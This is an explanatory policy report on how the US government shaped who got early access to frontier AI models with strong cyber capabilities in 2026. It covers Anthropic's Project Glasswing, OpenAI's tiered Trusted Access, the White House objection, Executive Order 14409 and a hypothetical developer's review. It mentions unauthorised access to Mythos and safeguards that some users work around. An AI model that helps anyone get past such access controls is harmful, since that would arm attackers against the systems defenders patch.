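# Government influence over who gets early access to frontier AI models

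## Staged release and the three questions of accountability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in April may look ordinary by December. Two American companies built the models at issue in 2026. Anthropic built Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI built the GPT series. Both companies offer hosted access to these models, meaning that customers use them without receiving copies. A customer sends a request through a website or from her own software, and the developer's servers run the model and return the answer.

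The alternative to hosted access is to hand over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer cannot take them back. With hosted access, the developer can admit one customer and refuse another, monitor what each of them does, and close an account in minutes, so a government that wants a say over who uses the model has to reach only one company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was cutting off every user of two models. A letter to the developer could not have cut off people who had already downloaded the weights.

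### Why developers release models in stages

Staged release means giving a model to a few customers first and to the public later. The main reason for it in 2026 was computer security. A model that finds software flaws is equally useful to people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Patches take time to write and install, so early access gives defenders a head start. Anthropic made this case in April for Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Claude Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long to less careful actors. Anthropic gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations.

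Developers also learn things from early customers that they cannot learn in the laboratory. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests in which the new model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. That left the model below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI still did not treat the results as conclusive, because no benchmark covers every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also expected its safeguards to block some honest work by mistake, and wanted to learn from the preview how often this happened.

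Staged release puts those without early access at a disadvantage. A bank in the first group can look for its own weaknesses weeks before a bank in the second. When OpenAI restricted the cyber capabilities of a later model, Astra, it acknowledged that this would also stop some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Early access is also worth money. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the government's programme for early users as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Until the summer of 2026, developers chose the early users themselves, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

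### From an objection to a shutdown

Officials can influence that list with very different degrees of force.

The mildest form is an objection, where an official tells the developer that the government disagrees with its plan but the developer remains free to go ahead. In late April the White House objected in this way to Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* is based on a Bloomberg report that cited an unnamed official.

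A request goes further, since the official now asks for something specific, such as a delay or a smaller first group. The developer can still refuse, but it may worry that refusing will hurt its chances the next time it needs a contract or a licence from the same government.

When approval covers named customers, officials accept or reject each organisation individually. A rejected customer then loses access because of a decision by someone it may never have dealt with. In practice, it can be hard to tell approval from a request. OpenAI wrote that it limited the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request and had shared its partners' participation with the government. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that only customers approved by the administration would get access. These two accounts leave open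 whether OpenAI sent the list for information or for a decision. The White House has denied giving approvals. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

Under an export licence requirement, the developer commits an offence if it supplies the model to certain people without the government's permission. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement can also apply inside the United States, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Officials can also lift the requirement selectively. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that, two weeks after the June letter,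 Commerce dropped it for organisations named in an annex to a second letter. The government was again approving named customers, but its decisions now had legal force.

The strongest measure is a shutdown, in which the developer withdraws the model from everyone. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that the June letter covered only foreign nationals, so it did not formally order a shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to be sure of complying. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* nonetheless called it the first time that the federal government had switched off a deployed frontier system. Both descriptions are defensible, since a judge would look at the order's terms, but all customers lost access.

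So the legal force of a measure is a poor guide to its practical force. De facto licensing is a system that is legally voluntary but in which developers wait for government approval. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that incentives can produce it without any threat, for instance where the government helps to choose the early customers and developers want a part in the choice. Reddy thinks it unlikely, after the events of June, that a developer would decline to take part and face no consequences. A delay is not necessarily a sign of government pressure, though. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August, it acted under its own safety policy and told the administration voluntarily, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

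### The agencies involved

Five US bodies recur in these events:

- The Commerce Department oversees trade and export policy; its Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the June letter to Anthropic.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Commerce, writes and enforces most export rules for commercial technology and decides on licences.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests AI models together with their developers, and tested GPT-5.6 before its public launch.
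- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's agency for signals intelligence and the protection of secret government networks.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) advises the President on cybersecurity policy from within the White House.

Of these, only Commerce, acting through BIS, can make it unlawful for a developer to serve a particular customer. The others test, classify and advise, but they still matter. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which has the NSA's director decide which models are "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The officials do not always agree on who is in charge. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a deepening clash between the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the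 Treasury had become too involved, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who thought Cairncross was too slow.

### Legal basis, transparency and recourse

On the day it shut down its two models, Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint is close to three questions that apply to any use of public power over a private company.

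Legal basis is the statute or other authority that empowers the government to act. In the *Youngstown* case of 1952, after President Truman had seized the country's steel mills, the Supreme Court held that a President's power to act must come from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution. An executive order can therefore direct agencies in using powers they already have, but it cannot create a new power over private companies. Trump did not try to create one in Executive Order 14409, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order's scheme for frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. Officials need no statute to raise an objection or make a request, but legal basis becomes a pressing question when refusal carries a penalty, or when the developer has good reason to think it will.

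Transparency concerns what the government discloses, and to whom. It might publish the fact of a decision, the test it applied, its reasons, or the names of the organisations it let in. It might also tell the developer things that it keeps from customers and the public. There are good grounds for some secrecy. Publishing a working jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, would help attackers. They seem less likely to benefit from knowing which office decides, under what power, and how an organisation can apply. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that a classified threshold also gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow the range of models it reviews without public notice or consultation.

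Recourse covers the ways an affected company or user can have a decision explained, reviewed or reversed, or be compensated for it. A developer that receives a letter from the government can ask to meet the officials who sent it, and Anthropic had daily talks with the government after the June order. A user abroad who loses access has a contract with the developer but usually no dealings with the Commerce Department. Neither can sue on the basis of Executive Order 14409 because, under section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights. Most executive orders include this clause, which does not affect people's rights under other laws.

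The answers depend on one another. A company that does not know the reasons for a decision cannot show that they are wrong, and its lawyers cannot argue that an agency exceeded its powers until they know which powers the agency claims.

### What an ordinary agency decision offers

The standard for most federal decisions is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs how US agencies make rules and decide individual cases. An agency that wants to restrict an everyday product, for example, first needs a statute in which Congress gave it power over that product. To make a general rule, it normally publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and invites public comments. It must then address the significant comments, publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and in most cases wait at least 30 days before the rule takes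 effect.

Decisions about a single company require fewer formal steps. Before an agency withdraws a licence, it must generally give the holder written notice of the facts that might justify withdrawal and a chance to fix the problem. It can skip these steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An agency that turns down a written application must promptly say so and briefly explain why.

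The agency must also be able to produce a record, meaning the material it had before it when it decided. A court judges the decision on that record and on the reasons the agency gave at the time. Under the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decision of 1943, government lawyers cannot defend the decision in court with new reasons. A person harmed by the decision can ask a federal court to set it aside as beyond the agency's statutory powers, or as "arbitrary" and "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), for example, the Supreme Court found that a federal agency had acted arbitrarily in dropping a car-safety requirement, partly because it had never considered simply requiring airbags. A court can also suspend a decision while the case is pending. It cannot award damages under the APA, so even a company that wins does not recover its lost sales this way.

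Much of this does not apply in matters of national security. Agencies need not invite comments on rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the Act. Courts also generally review only final decisions under the APA. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a decision is final when the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. An objection made over the telephone will rarely meet that test. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted export controls from most of the APA, including its provisions on court review. The APA therefore does not cover either end of the range very well, because the mild forms of influence have no legal effect and export licence requirements are largely exempt. It is still a useful measure of what companies and users ordinarily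 get.

The government's best defence for skipping these procedures is speed. Benno Kass, a spokesman for the Commerce Department, pointed out to Semafor that only two weeks passed between the June order and the partial return of Mythos, and a rule with a comment period usually takes many months. This is a real argument against comment periods when a security threat is moving fast, but a much weaker one against requiring an agency to name the statute and state its reasons, which it can do in the same letter as the order.

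### Timeline, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders.
- Late April: the White House objects to Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June: the Commerce Department closes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both for everyone.
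- 26 June: Commerce lifts the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions.
- 26 June: OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- 9 July: GPT-5.6 goes on public release, the date given in Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.
- Mid-July: the White House launches an AI clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and CNBC reports that the administration is dictating access to new models.
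- 1 August: the voluntary review framework falls due, by the reckoning of Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.
- 7 August: news breaks that OpenAI is slowing the release of Astra under its own safety policy.
- 3 September: OpenAI begins a phased release of GPT-6 Astra, with businesses first, as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported.
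- 29 September: the White House and AI developers sign an accord of voluntary commitments.
- 31 December: companies reach a deadline set under the accord.

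## Company-run access lists and the objection to wider access to Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves who could use their strongest hacking tools. Anthropic kept a whole model off the market and picked its users, while OpenAI sold its main model to everyone and relaxed the safeguards only for customers who proved their identity.

### Project Glasswing

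Anthropic built Project Glasswing around organisations whose software many people depend on. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations, but said that they all build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme. Everyone else apparently had to wait for an invitation.

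Partners could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, and were to share what they learned with each other where they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It did not plan to put this model on general sale, but wanted to develop better safeguards and then release other models of similar strength.

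### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI had started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. A week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wanted "clear, objective criteria" for admission, such as identity checks, and meant to automate them over time. Two days later, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up, most of them financial or security firms. Five were also Glasswing launch partners.

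By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a user's request for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers something safer, such as a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the attack so that the user can test her own systems, but will not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber also builds the live attack. OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It reserved the model for people who protect critical infrastructure, and attached stronger identity checks, monitoring and limits on approved uses.

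OpenAI announced Daybreak on 11 May, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Daybreak combined the three levels with a network of security companies and with Codex Security, a tool that scans code and proposes patches. Any company could also ask OpenAI for a scan. In June, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the company began letting security firms build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their own products. Their customers benefit from the model, but only the security firms can use it directly. A small hospital could therefore get help from its usual security supplier without applying to OpenAI.

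### The case for a short list, and against it

Defenders need a head start because they work more slowly than attackers. An attacker can use a new flaw on the day the model finds it, while a defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, fix it, test the fix and wait for users to install it. By June, Anthropic thought that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers gain a lead, even if defenders greatly outnumber them.

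A short list of a few dozen well-chosen maintainers can also protect people who are not on it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Once the maintainers had fixed these flaws, every user who installed the update was safer. Starting with a short list is also easier to correct, because a developer can add to the list later but cannot undo an attack. Simon Willison, an independent developer who was not on the list, concluded in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

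OpenAI made the opposing case in its April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It argued that attackers will not wait and that even middling models already help them. Many weaknesses lie outside the big shared programs, in ageing systems and uninstalled patches. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities have many such weaknesses, but an access list of large software makers leaves these organizations out. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

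OpenAI was criticising a competitor, but Anthropic came to agree with much of the criticism. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, wanted information about these models to reach more companies, although his bank was already testing Mythos.

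The argument for a short list depends on defenders having a tool that attackers lack, and that advantage was already shrinking. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported security tests suggesting that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Anyone could buy GPT-5.5, though a criminal would have to get around its safeguards. Limiting access to about 50 organisations was therefore sensible for a few weeks, while they patched widely shared software, but it became harder to justify with each month that passed.

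### Testing agreements with CAISI

The government already had a way to examine new models early. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after public release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements allow developers to hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers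 see what a model can do when it does not refuse. None of these accounts mentions any say over who a developer's customers are or any power to hold back a release. CAISI's results could inform an official who wanted to object, but the objection would have to rest on some other authority or be made without any.

### The objection of late April

By the middle of April the administration was alarmed by Mythos Preview but also wanted to use it. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn bank heads of the risks. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House and Anthropic were discussing the model's use in the federal government. The talks were awkward because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it usually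 reserves for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out when the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

The objection became public on Wednesday 29 April. The *Wall Street Journal* reported it first, and an unnamed administration official confirmed it to Bloomberg that night, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The official did not say who in the administration had told Anthropic about the objection, or when. The roughly 70 additions would have brought the total to about 120, the figure some accounts give, such as The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the White House rejected the plan, but the official described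 only a disagreement.

One reported reason for the objection was security. The Next Web wrote that officials were concerned about misuse. A small group in a private online forum had already got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. The other reason was computing capacity. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources said officials worried that Anthropic could not serve more users without making the model less useful to the government. The NSA and other agencies were already using Mythos. The Decoder, summarising the *Journal*, named the AI adviser David Sacks among those who believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors.

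A government would naturally raise the security concern, since each new organisation adds accounts that someone could steal or misuse. But the danger depends on how well each organisation protects its accounts, so the concern is a better argument for strict entry conditions than for a limit on the number of organisations. The government raised the capacity concern as a customer that feared slower service. Customers would normally deal with this by paying for reserved capacity, and few can also influence whom else their supplier serves.

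Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg but then disputed the point about capacity. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about admitting more organisations. Neither side gave figures, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

On 2 June, five weeks after the news broke, Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 new organisations, roughly twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. It said this followed several weeks of "close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries barely represented in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said a successful attack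 on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Anthropic would not tell Reuters who the new members were, though a spokesperson said some were government bodies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). It is not clear whether the officials dropped their objection, Anthropic changed its plan to satisfy them, or more computing power resolved the issue. Without the names, outsiders cannot check whether the original 70 got in or whether officials had any of them removed.

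### Legal basis, transparency and recourse in the Mythos case

The White House does not appear to have published any order, statute or written reasons for its objection, and press reports do not mention any. Anthropic could lawfully have gone ahead, but it had strong reasons not to. It was fighting the Pentagon in court, and the White House was drafting an executive action that might have let agencies get around the supply chain designation. No report shows that officials linked that action to the Mythos list, but Anthropic almost certainly saw the connection. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives the agency negotiating the contract a huge amount of power. She was discussing the Pentagon dispute. The Mythos case involved no contract, so courts and journalists had no terms to examine.

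Nearly everything known about the objection comes from unnamed officials and one short statement by Anthropic. Neither side named the 70 organisations, so some of them may not know they were on the list. Anthropic named only 11 of its first 50 or so partners and none of the 150 it announced later. OpenAI disclosed more about how people could qualify and which organisations had joined first.

Anthropic could argue with the officials, wait, or ignore them. An organisation hoping to join had no formal decision to challenge and probably no dealings with the White House. If Anthropic had turned it down on its own initiative, it would still have had no right of appeal, but it could have tried OpenAI. That alternative helps less if the same officials influence both companies' lists, as they reportedly did by July. Glasswing and Daybreak partners began to need government approval that month, according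 to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), although the White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

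## Executive Order 14409 and its voluntary review of new models

The White House objection in April concerned one company and one model. While Anthropic was still discussing the objection with officials, the White House was drafting a general procedure for new models. President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, the same day Anthropic announced its 150 new partners.

Executive Order 14409 fills three pages of the *Federal Register*. Most of it directs agencies to protect their own computers, and one paragraph sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The order addresses access to new models mainly in Section 3, which is less than a page long.

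### What Section 3 provides

Under Section 3, the Treasury, Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security have 60 days to build a test and a procedure. Defense acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and it measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The process is classified, so only people with a security clearance can see how it works. Officials also set a threshold, and a model that crosses it is a covered frontier model. The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities or say where the threshold lies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the missing definition among the matters Congress might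 want to examine. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials.

The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Strictly, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, but lawyers have generally taken it to include deciding whether a particular model crosses it. On that reading, the director both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that nobody with the right expertise outside the agencies would be in a position to catch mistakes. The law firm Ropes & Gray found it notable that the job went to an intelligence agency rather than the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards body that houses CAISI.

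The procedure is a "voluntary framework" that officials are to design with AI developers. Under it, developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will use the model early.

The government's 30 days with a model come before its release to trusted partners, and the public gets it later still. Press accounts often missed this. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), for example, described the 30 days as coming before public release. If the government has a model for 30 days and the partners then have it for six weeks, the public gets it more than ten weeks after the government does.

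A developer can turn down all three options, but its model may still be labeled a covered model, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, noted in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, considered a covered model a strong candidate for export controls.

Section 2 contains a separate route to early access. It directs CISA to help public agencies and critical infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. OpenAI had said a short access list would leave out much the same organisations. But the order does not require any developer to supply the models.

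### The clause on licensing

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. If the Treasury cited Section 3 as authority to require a permit from every developer, developers' lawyers could point to this rule of interpretation, and a judge would almost certainly agree with them.

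The clause does not ban licensing, although David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). An agency that already has a licensing power under a statute keeps it, because section 5(a) leaves existing legal powers alone. Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the clause does not address export controls, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called this a "stark contradiction" of the order. Commerce's action fit poorly with what the administration had told developers, but it did not legally conflict with the order, because Commerce relied on its export rules and not on section 3.

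The clause also covers only mandatory requirements, so officials can still make insistent requests. Any president can remove the clause by signing another order.

### From 90 days to 30

Earlier in the spring the administration had considered a much stricter approach. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, floated a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Technology companies and other parts of the White House pushed back, and by 20 May the plan was voluntary. Under the leaked draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, developers would share models with the government "up to 90 days" before releasing them to trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) instead reported that they would do so at least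 90 days before public release.

Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May in front of the heads of the largest AI companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some guests were already flying in. Sacks had telephoned the President that morning. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also spoken to Trump in the hours before, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The industry was divided over the draft, which OpenAI supported, according to a source in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

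Sacks had reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review would become compulsory licensing. The signed order does very little to address that worry. Section 3 differs from the leaked draft in only two ways that matter. It changes 90 days to 30 and adds the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. The licensing clause is identical, so the sentence that Sacks praised in June was already in the draft he had helped to stop in May. The leaked text also shows that the draft did not propose a mandatory review, contrary to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) correctly found that the "core architecture" had survived, including the classified review.

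Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. This is plausible, since a developer can probably fit 30 days of government testing alongside its own final checks, but probably not 90. The shorter period also reduces the government's workload. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have had about six models to test at any one time with 90-day reviews, but about two with 30-day reviews.

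Frazier and Rozenshtein supported even the 90-day version, though they accepted that it would slow companies down and let officials "pick winners and losers" among trusted partners. They expected that without an order, officials would still get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. The April objection to Anthropic's list fits that description fairly well. Whether the order improved on such informal dealings depends on how much of the new procedure developers and the public can see.

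### Could the President have required a permit?

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump gave up nothing in section 3(c) because he had no licensing power. A permit system would need an existing or new statute, and the order cites none. The order opens with the usual reference to the Constitution and the laws of the United States, and Section 3 names no Act of Congress. The article predicts that courts would immediately block a permit requirement, and that even a Supreme Court friendly to Trump would be reluctant to approve one without an arguable basis in statute. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) takes the same view of what an executive order can do.

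The *Youngstown* decision supports them. In a separate opinion that courts still use as a guide, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress is opposed. Congress has not required a licence to release an AI model, so a permit rule would at best fall into the uncertain middle category. The administration would no doubt cite national security, but Truman lost despite making the same argument during the Korean War.

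Some existing statutes reach AI developers. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defence, to make developers report information to the Commerce Department. Wilson Sonsini took the addition of the Commerce Secretary to Section 3 as a reminder that this power still exists. However, a duty to report does not make developers wait for permission. Export controls do require permission, but they concern foreign countries and foreign nationals.

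The Just Security argument therefore seems right about a general permit for releasing models to Americans, but it is less reassuring about what officials can do with several narrower powers, or with informal requests that leave a court nothing to strike down.

### Why a voluntary scheme can be hard to refuse

In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale assured its clients that developers keep control of when they release a model, but warned that the order's provisions "may well migrate into procurement standards", industry-specific guidance, and contracts.

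This could happen without new licensing power, because the government would act as a buyer. CISA issues binding security directives to federal agencies, which often write these requirements into their contracts, as Wilson Sonsini noted. An agency could decide to buy AI only from companies that had submitted their models for review. A developer that refused would break no law but would lose the sale. If bank regulators then recommended the same precaution, the developer would lose some banks as customers too.

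Ropes & Gray also expected pressure from competitors. When most companies join a voluntary scheme, it tends to become a "standard of care", the level of caution that courts expect of a responsible business. If a developer skips the review and a criminal later uses its model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers will ask why the developer avoided a test that its competitors took.

The government is also an unusually important customer. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). A developer may therefore hope to sell to the same agency that decides whether its model is covered.

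These warnings are mostly forecasts. Neither WilmerHale nor Ropes & Gray pointed to a federal contract that already required the review, and law firms have a commercial interest in alerting clients to risks. CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, since the major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. Just Security suggested that the leading companies might welcome the scheme because a closed group of trusted partners would protect them against smaller competitors. Still, any developer considering whether to refuse the government would remember the supply chain label that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, even though that dispute was not about testing.

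### One developer's passage through the review

Northlake is a hypothetical American developer whose new model is unusually good at finding software flaws. It plans to give 40 security companies hosted access on day 45 and to sell the model to everyone on day 90. The analysis below uses the text of the order. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Developers who have seen the framework may therefore know more.

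On day 1, Northlake asks the government whether its model is covered. The order does not specify which office should receive the question, and there is no published standard Northlake could have used to predict the answer. De Mooy contrasts this with encryption export rules, which for decades set a public threshold based on key length while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

From day 2 to day 25, the NSA runs its tests. It has no deadline for replying, so Northlake must either keep its launch on hold or go ahead without an answer.

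Day 26. The model is covered. Northlake might get a full report or only the result, and the order provides no appeal.

From day 27 to day 34, Northlake decides to cooperate and the two sides negotiate terms. "Access" could mean using the model on Northlake's servers or receiving a copy of the weights, which would be much riskier for the company. The order calls for "appropriate" protection of confidential information and intellectual property but sets no standard terms and no deadline for reaching an agreement. WilmerHale advised developers to negotiate carefully over trade secrets, weights and who else would see the material.

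On day 35, government testers log in for the first time. Northlake counts the 30 days from that day, though officials might prefer to count from the day their full set of tests is running. De Mooy points out that the order does not settle when the period starts or on what grounds officials can extend it.

On day 65, the time for review is up by Northlake's count. Officials do not have to deliver or explain a finding, and Northlake is free to go ahead. But the signed order does not say what happens if officials have found something worrying and ask for two more weeks. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in May that the draft would put off the question of what to do when the review found a problem. De Mooy proposes that the model should be free for release when the time runs out, unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons.

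By day 66, nobody has asked for more time, and Northlake shows officials its list of 40 security companies. The officials dislike three of them. The order has the two sides "collaborate" on choosing partners, but does not say who makes the final decision or what makes a company trustworthy. Northlake drops the three companies to avoid a dispute. Nobody tells the companies that they were dropped or why, and they have nobody to appeal to. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. For now, a company that wants to be chosen can do little except approach officials directly, which is easier with an office in Washington.

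On day 70, the remaining 37 companies start work, 25 days later than planned. The order puts no limit on how long this stage lasts. As Just Security observes, a developer and the government could agree never to release a model more widely.

On day 115, Northlake puts the model on general sale. The order doesn't require it to get anyone's approval, and it could have done the same on day 1.

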